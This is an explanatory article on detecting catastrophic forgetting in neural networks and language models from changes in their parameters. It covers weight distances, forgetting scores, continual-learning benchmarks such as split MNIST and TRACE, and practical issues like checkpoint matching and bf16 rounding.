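# Detecting catastrophic forgetting from changes in a model's parameters

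## Forgetting, and why one would look for it in the weights

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on tasks it learned earlier, caused by training it on later ones. Older papers also call it catastrophic interference. It affects large language models today, as it did the small networks of the 1980s, and it is the main reason continual learning, training one model on a changing stream of data, is hard.

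A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Most parameters are weights, the multipliers on connections between units, and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment.

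In sequential training, someone trains a network on task A, saves a copy as the reference checkpoint, and then trains the network on task B alone. Later changes in the parameters can be measured from that checkpoint. The second stage doesn't use task A, but both tasks share the same parameters. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses and η is the step size, one small step on task B changes the loss on task A by roughly −η (g_A · g_B). This dot product has one term per parameter, and *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) uses those terms to sort the parameters of a language model. The step raises the loss on task A through parameters where the two gradients have opposite signs and lowers it through those where the signs agree, so forgetting begins when the increases outweigh the decreases.

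The same network can learn both tasks if the training interleaves examples of the two. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, make this standard argument against blaming forgetting on a lack of capacity. A setting of the weights that suits both tasks exists, but training on task B alone doesn't steer towards it.

### From addition sums to language models

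Researchers expected some forgetting from the start, but only a mild amount. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors conjectured that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found much more severe forgetting, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got all of them right, and then on the sums that involve a two. Within one to five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually, which is why the effect in networks was called "catastrophic".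 In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same severe forgetting in networks of several types and sizes.

French attributed catastrophic forgetting to a network's single set of shared weights. Those shared weights also let the network generalise and cope with degraded input, which makes the cause hard to remove. The general form of this problem is the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. A network with frozen weights has perfect stability but no plasticity. Learning normally changes some weights, so a forgetting detector that flags every change is useless.

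The remedies of the 1990s mostly reduced the overlap between the internal patterns for old and new items, or mixed old examples back into training. Interest revived in 2013, when two groups showed that modern deep networks forget too. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) then proposed elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The method pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task. Most attempts to detect forgetting from parameters are based on this method.

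Despite all of this, *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists forgetting as a persistent challenge when developers train a language model on one task after another. According to Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), no one has settled where in the weights the old learning is stored.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what "forgetting" means. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, distinguish a tradition that equates forgetting with drift in the parameters from one that equates it with falling performance. Under the first definition, measuring the drift detects forgetting automatically. Detection is only an interesting problem under the second, where a change in the weights is evidence of a loss of ability. Even a fall in performance doesn't always mean the ability is lost for good.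 *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought it back.

### Why anyone would look at the weights

The obvious way to find out whether a model has forgotten something is to test it. Often that is harder than it sounds.

First, the old data may be unavailable. Replay, which mixes old training examples into the new training, is the most effective remedy known, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that pretraining data is rarely available for modern models. Companies that publish a model's weights often keep the training data private. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 modified versions of one such model, Llama-2 7B, on the download site Hugging Face in July 2025. Anyone can subtract the original's weights from those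 of a modified version without seeing either model's training data.

A general-purpose model also has too many abilities to test. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls the set of prior tasks "vast or even unbounded". Its experiments on language models used six benchmarks to represent everything the model could already do, so they would have missed any loss outside those six.

Tests can also be slow. In an extreme case from materials science, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, worked with a network that predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them. Checking it required quantum-mechanical reference calculations. They computed reference data for 126 of the 1,890 possible compositions in one family of materials, and for only 45 when the property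 was how fast lithium ions move, which took the most computation. Comparing two checkpoints takes one pass over the parameters. If old knowledge can vanish within fifteen trials, as it did in the addition experiment, a check quick enough to run constantly is appealing.

### Measuring a change in the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. The displacement is the list of resulting parameter changes, each calculated as the new value minus the reference value. This list can have billions of entries, so people summarise it by a weight distance, a single number for its size. The most common weight distance is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

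Most parameters are in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A weight matrix W multiplies a list of numbers a, the activations from earlier in the network, to produce another list, Wa. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output for the same input changes by ΔW·a. The effect therefore depends on the input as well as on the size of ΔW, and when ΔW·a is zero, the output stays the same.

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). Each piece multiplies the input's component along the input direction by the singular value, and the result points along the output direction. When a few singular values of ΔW are much larger than the rest, the fine-tuning made a few strong changes, and the corresponding singular vectors give their directions.

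The number of pieces with non-zero strength is the rank of the matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that fixes this number in advance. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* sums up LoRA's record as less forgetting but worse performance on the new task.

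One can also measure change in a model's outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's for each outcome, then averaging these logarithms, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the old model gave two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% and the new one gives each 50%, the divergence from old to new is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). From new to old it is about 0.51, so the direction matters. Unlike a weight distance, KL divergence requires running both models on some inputs.

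To judge whether any such number tracks forgetting, researchers fine-tune a model many times under different settings and compare the number with the measured loss of old ability. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, describes how closely the two follow a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted line or curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, obtained an R² of 0.96 for KL divergence on the new task in a small image network and 0.71 in language models.

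### The same distance, different damage

One reason to look for forgetting in the weights is that, given the same code and input, they determine the model's output probabilities. If the weights have not changed, the model has forgotten nothing. If they have changed, it is harder to tell whether the model has forgotten anything.

Suppose a toy network has two parameters, and near its best setting for the old task, the old loss rises by 50x² when the first parameter moves by x but by only 0.5y² when the second moves by y. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same distance raises it by only 0.005. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, may even move the parameters a long way without changing the function the network computes. Fine-tuning seldom makes such an exact swap, but the example rules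 out any universal formula for converting the distance the parameters move into how much the old loss rises.

French wrote of "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning. He cited evidence that tiny changes in a network's starting weights had enormous effects on how long it took to learn, but this evidence is indirect because learning time doesn't measure how much a network retains.

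The experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to the point. They fine-tuned their network on 1,000 configurations of a single lithium compound in several ways, and tracked both the mean absolute change in the parameters and the loss on a sample of the original data. Plain fine-tuning moved the parameters a long way and forgot badly. Replay moved them a long way too, and forgot far less. A run with a tenth of the usual learning rate moved about as far as the runs with elastic weight consolidation, yet its loss on the old data was much higher. When they trained only the output block, the average parameter hardly moved and the network still forgot. (An average over all parameters will naturally hide a change packed into a few of them.)

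They also added random noise to the original network, and when the noise was spread evenly, accuracy began to collapse at a noise level of about 0.01. When they put more of the same total noise on the parameters they had estimated to be unimportant, accuracy held up to about 0.1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a network that played the video game Breakout, but they also found that noise confined to directions they had estimated to be completely harmless still lowered the score.

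This result comes from one materials model, but Shenfeld and colleagues report much the same from their image network, where forgetting was sometimes absent after large shifts and present after small ones. Sanati and colleagues object in principle that a measure based on parameter change can count an update as forgetting even when it preserves information.

In the materials study, however, the replay run's large distance from the original weights was a hint of damage that did not show up in the test on old data. The run kept its loss on the old data low, but it later failed on certain materials outside its training data that the original network had handled correctly.

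### Prevention and detection

One can use a weight distance to prevent forgetting by adding it to the loss during training, as a penalty that discourages the weights from moving. One can also compute it during or after training as a warning signal, to detect forgetting. Researchers separated prevention from detection early on. French's note on a 1993 workshop, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, has the subtitle "Can it be predicted, can it be prevented?" Almost everything the note reports concerns prevention, as does most of the work since.

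The success of penalties that keep a model close to its old weights doesn't show that weight changes can reveal forgetting. Such a penalty works if staying close to the old weights preserves the old ability. A detector will be used on models whose weights have already moved, so it requires something like the converse, that moving away destroys the ability.

In digit-recognition experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalised movement in all weights equally. The network kept much more of its performance on the old task but could not learn the new one properly, because the penalty blocked harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A detector based on the same unweighted distance would treat both kinds of change as signs of forgetting.

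Weighting the parameters by importance makes distance a better guide to forgetting, but not a fully reliable one. Kim and colleagues combined elastic weight consolidation with replay and found that the combined method moved the parameters further than consolidation alone but caused less forgetting, so ranking the two models by distance would have put them in the wrong order.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that damping small updates to one matrix during training, the one that converts a language model's internal state into a score for each token, removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable settings. Editing the matrix's drifted rows after training recovered less than 5%. Limiting changes during training can therefore prevent harm that correcting the same weights afterwards cannot undo, so even a successful intervention leaves open how much one can learn about forgetting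 from the final change in the weights.

Evidence for detection has to come from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers fine-tune many models in different ways, compute the distance for each without using the old tasks, and check whether the models with larger distances forgot more. This check requires a reliable measure of how much each model forgot.

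## Measuring forgetting itself: benchmarks and scores

Researchers measure forgetting by training a network on several tasks in order and, after each one, testing it on every task so far. The results form an accuracy matrix. Its entry R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j once the network has finished training on task i, usually on examples held back from training. A made-up matrix for three tasks might look like this:

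| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

### Three scores from one matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed two of the usual scores. One is average accuracy, the mean of the last row, here (0.75 + 0.92 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.877. It mixes learning with retention. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one, although only the first has forgotten anything.

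Backward transfer (BWT) isolates the change on old tasks. For T tasks it is

BWT = 1/(T−1) × Σ_{j<T} (R_{T,j} − R_{j,j}),

the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after learning it, averaged over those tasks. In the example, task 1 changes by 0.75 − 0.95 = −0.20 and task 2 by 0.92 − 0.97 = −0.05, so backward transfer is −0.125. The last task doesn't count because no training came after it.

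The forgetting score, from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, starts from the best earlier accuracy instead:

F = 1/(T−1) × Σ_{j<T} (max_{i<T} R_{i,j} − R_{T,j}).

Task 1 fell from its peak of 0.97 to 0.75, a loss of 0.22. Task 2 lost 0.05, so the average loss is 0.135. This is higher than 0.125 because training on task 2 temporarily improved task 1 by 0.02, and the forgetting score includes the loss of that gain while backward transfer does not.

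Using the maximum biases the forgetting score upward, because test scores are noisy and the highest of several tends to exceed the true accuracy. A network whose true accuracy never changed would still get a slightly positive score on average.

Papers also define "forgetting" with different formulas. Some include the final score in the maximum, which stops the result from going negative. *CLASP* (2026) compared this variant with the original on image generators that learned ten concepts in sequence. The two agreed to within 0.0004 for the baseline methods, because those methods' scores had peaked before the end. The choice matters more when forgetting is close to zero, which is where a warning threshold might lie. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) divides the drop by the initial accuracy, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 scores 0.33 and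 a fall from 0.30 to zero scores 1.

These scores are hard to interpret without the accuracy just after learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks of rotated digits. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each task's data and −0.40 with five. But their figures imply that the average accuracy just after learning also rose, from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network that trained for longer had more accuracy to lose. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) warns that a difference in backward transfer can include such a difference in learning, and reports both. Without both measures, a detector might seem to predict forgetting when it actually predicts how well the network first learned the task.

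A complete matrix for T tasks takes T(T+1)/2 tests, which is 55 for ten tasks and 5,050 for a hundred. When the old ability comes from pretraining, it is enough to subtract the new score from the reference checkpoint's score on the same test.

### What the network has to decide

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or hard depending on what information the network is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the standard classification, which has three scenarios. Split MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, illustrates all three. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

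In task-incremental learning, the network receives a label with each test image saying which task it belongs to. If the task is to tell 0s from 1s, the network only has to choose between those two digits. Many experiments give each task its own output layer, or "head". One could even train a separate network for each task, which would prevent forgetting entirely.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the network doesn't know which task an image comes from. For split MNIST, it must decide whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes so far, which by the end means all ten digits. It therefore has to distinguish a 1 from a 7 without having trained on the two together. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) calls the task-incremental scenario the easiest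 and the class-incremental one the hardest.

The choice of which answers a test allows can change the measured forgetting even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a network with one shared output layer is shown a 1 after training on the last task, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to "1", 0.1 to "0" and 0.6 to "7". Its answer is correct if the test allows only 0 and 1, but wrong if it allows all ten digits. The weights have moved the same distance in both cases, so a weight distance can predict forgetting only once the test is specified.

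### Image benchmarks

MNIST, the dataset behind split MNIST, is a collection of small greyscale images of the ten digits. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of each image, with one fixed random shuffle per task. The labels stay the same, so the benchmark tests whether a network can still recognise digits under one arrangement of pixels while learning another. Rotated MNIST turns all the digits by a fixed angle in each task, so experimenters can choose how similar the tasks are.

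Permuted MNIST is too artificial to validate a detector. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, point out that new situations in the real world usually resemble old ones, so a network tends to make confident mistakes about them. Permuted digits look like nothing the network has seen, so its predictions start out uncertain. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when a network spreads its probability over more answers. The average entropy on the second task was 0.45 for permuted MNIST and 0.003 for split MNIST.

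Split MNIST with separate heads, by contrast, is too easy. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) reports that current methods with separate heads exceed 99% accuracy on the classic MNIST benchmarks. If nearly every run keeps nearly all of its accuracy, there is little forgetting to predict.

Farquhar and Gal also argue that these designs overstate the performance of methods that penalise changes to important weights, such as elastic weight consolidation, and they show several such methods failing on harder tests. This matters for weight-based detection in particular because a detector built on the same weighted distances could look just as good on the same easy benchmarks. Farquhar and Gal ask for benchmarks with later inputs that resemble earlier ones, one shared output layer, no task labels at test time, no unrestricted retraining on old tasks, and more than two tasks.

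Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into tasks, but papers divide them differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks of five classes, *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) used ten tasks of ten, and *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used five tasks of 20. Their forgetting scores are therefore not comparable. The images are harder to classify than digits, but that doesn't fix a weak design, and Farquhar and Gal extend their criticism of split MNIST to CIFAR-100 with separate heads.

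CORe50, which Vincenzo Lomonaco and Davide Maltoni released in 2017, is closer to what a robot's camera might see. It contains short videos of 50 household objects, filmed in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Experimenters can introduce new objects or show old ones under new conditions, so they can test whether a network keeps recognising an object as its surroundings change. Farquhar and Gal consider specialised datasets of this kind useful within their subfields but not as general benchmarks for continual learning.

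### Benchmarks for language models

TRACE, released in 2023, is the best-known sequence of tasks for language models. Its eight tasks come in a fixed order and include science questions, arithmetic, code completion and summarisation, in English, Chinese and German. *SAE-FD* (2026) reports 5,000 training and 500 test examples for each task. According to *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025), TRACE's designers looked for datasets on which language models start out weak. A model can therefore learn something from each task that it may later forget. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses TRACE, with models such as Qwen3-8B.

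The official TRACE protocol requires an exact match on the classification tasks, checks only the first character of an answer to a science question, and grades code by its similarity to a reference. A model that still knows the right label but adds a few words gets no credit on an exact-match task, and this counts as forgetting in the matrix. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, which uses a sequence of three tasks, avoids this problem by scoring the content of an answer separately from whether it ends exactly where it should.

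Papers also use different versions of TRACE. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) uses six of the eight tasks, with 3,000 training examples each, and scores them all with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) lists 16,000 test examples, although 500 for each of the eight tasks would total 4,000.

The fixed task order is perhaps the bigger limitation for validating a detector. *Training Prompt Matters* also builds sequences of five tasks from SuperNI, a large collection of written instructions with example answers. One of its analyses covers 120 task sequences on Llama-2-7b-chat, which makes it much easier to tell a real relationship from an accident of one ordering.

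Newer work has moved in two directions, one of which is towards longer sequences of tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses streams of 100 question-and-answer tasks and separately reports forgetting, final accuracy and accuracy just after learning. Because it studies memorisation, it tests models on their own training examples, so a good score doesn't show that a model can apply an old skill to new cases.

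Another shift is towards measuring the abilities a model had before fine-tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examines whether the later stages of training erode the broad knowledge from pretraining, and finds that the usual comparison of average accuracy before and after is too crude. If a model loses the answers to 100 questions and gains the answers to 100 others, its average stays the same. Counting the questions it used to get right and now gets wrong reveals the loss.

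CapTrack, a framework from Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), defines forgetting as drift that makes a model's behaviour and the user's experience worse, which includes more than lost facts. This definition suits a general-purpose model better than accuracy alone, but it leaves the evaluator to decide which changes count as worse. For example, shorter answers after fine-tuning may be a loss or may be what the developer wanted.

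### When to test

Most experiments test old tasks only after the network has finished learning a new one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested them after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply at the start of a new task and then partly recovered. They named this drop the stability gap and found it even in methods designed to prevent forgetting.

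In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks while replaying some old examples. The usual tests, at the end of each task, gave a final average accuracy of 32.9%. Testing at every update showed that the lowest accuracy on each old task averaged only 0.5%. With tests every 1,000 updates, that average was 3.6%, so infrequent testing missed some of the lowest accuracies.

Replay reacts late because a network that has just learned the old examples gets almost no gradient from them, so the new task dominates the first updates. Replay counteracts this only after performance on the old examples starts to worsen. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar flaw because its penalty, like the weight distance, is zero at the reference checkpoint and very small just after it. A detector that waits for a large weight change may therefore miss a sharp early drop in old-task performance,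 and one that reports only at the end of training cannot show that the drop happened.

An old ability can also come back without replay. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* trained a small language model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, there was no collapse, and recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

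A simplified model of the same process suggests why. Early training shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, which favours the new answers but leaves the old facts distinguishable from one another. Much of this shift reverses once the model has learned the new facts. The lasting damage comes from slower changes to the representations of individual facts, which keep accumulating. Testing when performance on the old facts is at its lowest would therefore greatly exaggerate the permanent loss.

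Measured forgetting also depends on which part of the network is tested. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reset the final classifier of a network that had forgotten a task, left the earlier layers unchanged, and recovered 75.7% of the original performance. The network had still failed from a user's point of view, but most of the information behind the old ability remained. A detector meant to predict lost behaviour therefore needs a different target from one meant to predict erased knowledge.

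### Differences below zero accuracy

Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks that both misclassify an image whose true class is the first of four:

| | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Both networks score zero on this image, but network A almost got it right. One proposed score, the confusion margin, adds 1 to the probability of the true class and subtracts the highest probability. It gives 0.99 for network A and 0.35 for network B. Another uses the rank of the true class, which is second for A and last for B.

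Anwar and colleagues tried these scores on split CIFAR-100. Among 31 measurements where accuracy on a class was zero, the middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50, and some reached 0.85. The probability of the true class was much less informative, with its middle half between 0.00 and 0.01. A score based on KL divergence also clustered near zero, between 0.02 and 0.04, partly because it doesn't measure any further decline once the network does worse than a uniform guess. The ordinary loss has no such limit. When they used these measures to choose which old classes to replay, the trend in the loss worked about as well as their best new scores.

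Their experiments don't establish that a network with a higher margin will recover its old ability more easily, but the scores do give a detector a finer target than a row of zeros. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) found that loss is more sensitive than accuracy in language models too. It compared two methods of choosing which LoRA parameters to mask. Loss distinguished the methods, mostly because of one medical task, while the accuracy difference averaged 0.94 percentage points over seven repeats, with a 95% interval from −2.91 to 4.80.

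### How many layers to train

Iordache and colleagues varied how many layers could change. They used a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers, and trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. They repeated this with five continual-learning methods on five datasets, using 11 task orders for each.

Forgetting and gradient size both generally increased with trained depth. The ranking of the five methods also changed. Average agreement between rankings at different depths ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 on Kendall's τ, a scale on which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A value of 0.49 means that about a quarter of the pairs of methods swapped places.

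If both the updates and the forgetting grow with depth, testing a detector on pooled runs of different depths can produce a correlation even when there is none at any single depth. Iordache and colleagues checked each depth separately for one method on one dataset, and found that gradient size tracked forgetting more closely when more blocks could change. They used the same training settings at every depth, so some of the differences between depths may come from poor tuning. Their network also started from random weights, so its frozen blocks had never learned anything, unlike the frozen layers of a pretrained language model.

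### How similar the tasks are

As one might expect, a very different new task sometimes causes the most forgetting. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between successive MNIST tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the lowest accuracy on each old task, averaged across tasks, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the opposite can also happen. They analysed a linear model that learns two tasks, where the second task randomly rotates a fraction α of the dimensions of the first task's data. If the model has only just enough parameters to fit the data, the worst-case expected forgetting, after rescaling, is 2α, so less similar tasks always cause more of it. With far more parameters than the data require, it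 becomes

α²(1 − α)².

This is zero for identical tasks, rises to 0.0625 at α = 0.5, and falls back to zero when the rotation covers every dimension. Neural networks trained on images with shuffled pixels showed a similar pattern.

The formula also shows how weight distance can be a misleading measure of forgetting. When there are many spare parameters, their equations imply that the second task moves the weights by a distance proportional to α. Only a fraction 1 − α of this distance affects the first task, so forgetting depends on the square of α(1 − α). At α = 1 the weights move furthest, but the model forgets nothing because they move in directions that the first task doesn't use.

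In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) found that, on real sequences of image tasks, final error rose with the total difficulty of the tasks but had little or even negative correlation with the dissimilarity between neighbouring ones. Final error includes error on tasks that the network never learned well, so this isn't direct evidence about forgetting. It is still a good reason to test a detector on similar, intermediate and very different tasks, and to vary their difficulty separately.

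### Choosing a benchmark

No benchmark covers every use. The small digit sets are good for checking code and running controlled experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used one of them, ParityMNIST, to compare predictors of forgetting. Tests provide stronger evidence when the amount of forgetting varies between runs and the network cannot rely on task labels.

| Purpose | Benchmark | What to record |
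|---|---|---|
| Check that the measurements work | Permuted MNIST, or split MNIST with one shared output layer | The full accuracy matrix |
| Study the effect of task similarity | Rotated MNIST at several angles | Accuracy at frequent intervals, especially early in each task |
| Validate a detector for image classifiers | Class-incremental split CIFAR-100, with several task orders and trained depths | Forgetting score, accuracy just after learning, and loss on old tasks |
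| Test recognition under changing conditions | CORe50 | Results for each object and filming session |
| Validate a detector for language models that learn a series of tasks | All eight TRACE tasks, plus SuperNI sequences in different orders | Scores for each task, with content and format separate |
| Find losses of abilities from before fine-tuning | The same broad set of questions and behavioural tests before and after, including refusal tests where safety matters | Each answer that changed from right to wrong, as well as the averages |

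## Measuring the size and shape of the weight change

Computing a weight distance is mostly subtraction, but the wrong reference checkpoint or a rounding error can produce a plausible number unrelated to the training.

### Preparing the checkpoints

Anyone who ran the new training should already have the reference checkpoint. Someone who downloaded the model has to work out which checkpoint it came from, and the obvious candidate may be wrong.

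Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the published fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, with the main published base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00 over all 112 matrices. The cosine is the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their L2 norms, and it is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The two models didn't share a random starting point. A checkpoint from a later stage of pretraining, published on a separate branch, had a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model and was evidently the one it was fine-tuned from. Altaf found cosines of at least 0.99 for ordinary instruction-tuned releases, but between 0.20 and 0.60 for maths and coding models that had trained on far more data. A low value therefore doesn't by itself prove that the comparison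 uses the wrong base model, but a value near zero is a strong warning that it does.

The next step is to match the matrices by name and shape. If the fine-tuning used LoRA, the change to each weight matrix is the product of a pair of thin matrices, multiplied by the scaling factor in the LoRA settings. Measuring the thin matrices themselves would be misleading, because doubling one and halving the other changes their sizes but not their product.

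Some parameters have no counterpart in the reference checkpoint. When an image classifier learns new classes, for example, its output layer gains weights that have no earlier values to subtract. It is simplest to exclude these new weights, but the output weights for old classes should be included. Changes in normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, should be reported separately, because these layers have few parameters and add little to the total even though each parameter can affect a whole channel.

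Altaf measured only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and the MLP matrices, which process each token separately. This left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the developer's training after pretraining had also changed the embeddings, by 13%, and a distance computed over only the attention and MLP matrices would not include this change.

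Finally, one should count the parameters that are exactly equal in the two checkpoints. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if a weight changes by less than half of that, it is rounded back to its old value. With a learning rate of 0.00002, common optimisers move a weight by roughly 0.00002 per step, and rounding can cancel every step. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. Later runs used 32-bit weights, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

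Rounding a model once, after training, does less harm, but it still matters when the update is small. Between the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the published weights are identical. The distance measured between the published weights is correct for the files people run, but it may understate how much training changed the weights before rounding.

### Computing the distance

The L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is worth computing alongside the L2 distance because comparing the two gives a rough idea of whether a few weights changed a lot or many changed a little. Changing one weight by 1 gives an L1 and an L2 distance of 1. Changing a hundred weights by 0.1 each gives the same L2 distance but an L1 distance of 10.

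Relative weight change adjusts for the original size of the weights. For a matrix W it is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm of all the entries. The way one combines the layers can change the result a great deal. Suppose one layer has norm 100 and changes by 1, while another has norm 1 and changes by 0.5. Their relative changes are 1% and 50%, with a mean of 25.5%. Pooling all the weights first gives 1.1%, because the large layer dominates. It is best to record every layer and to state which kind of overall figure one is using.

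Typical values vary widely. Altaf compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found relative changes between 1% and 13%. For three specialist maths and coding models, the change was between 89% and 156%. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for ordinary photographs and found an average change of about 5%. For models of satellite imagery, the average across three benchmarks was nearly 50%. They studied how models adapt to new tasks and did not measure forgetting, but their results make it hard to call any percentage large in general.

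### Moving far without changing anything

Even after adjusting for the size of the weights, a large weight change can leave a network's output the same. For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. With weights (1, 1), an input of 2 gives an output of 2. With weights (10, 0.1), the first layer gives 20 and the second reduces it to 2. The two networks' outputs match for every input, because multiplying a number by ten before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it by ten afterwards.

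Changing the network's two weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) moves them by √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.04, or 640% of their original norm, but the network forgets nothing because its output depends only on their product, which is still 1. Changing them from (1, 1) to (1, 0) moves them by only 1 and makes every output zero.

The same weight change can also do very different amounts of damage to two networks that initially compute the same function. Lowering the second weight by 0.1 reduces the output by 10% if the network starts at (1, 1), but reduces it to zero if the network starts at (10, 0.1). Fine-tuning rarely rescales a unit by a factor of ten, so distances are easier to compare among runs that start from the same checkpoint than across different models.

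### Net displacement and path length

The distances so far measure net displacement, the straight-line distance from the reference checkpoint to the final weights. Path length is the sum of the distances the weights move at each training step. If a weight goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, its net displacement is 0 and its path length is 2.

A network's output depends on its present weights, so net displacement is a more natural measure than path length for detecting forgetting that remains after training. A long path with a small displacement may still be a reason to look for temporary forgetting during training. Measuring path length properly requires recording every step, because saved checkpoints don't capture back-and-forth movement between them.

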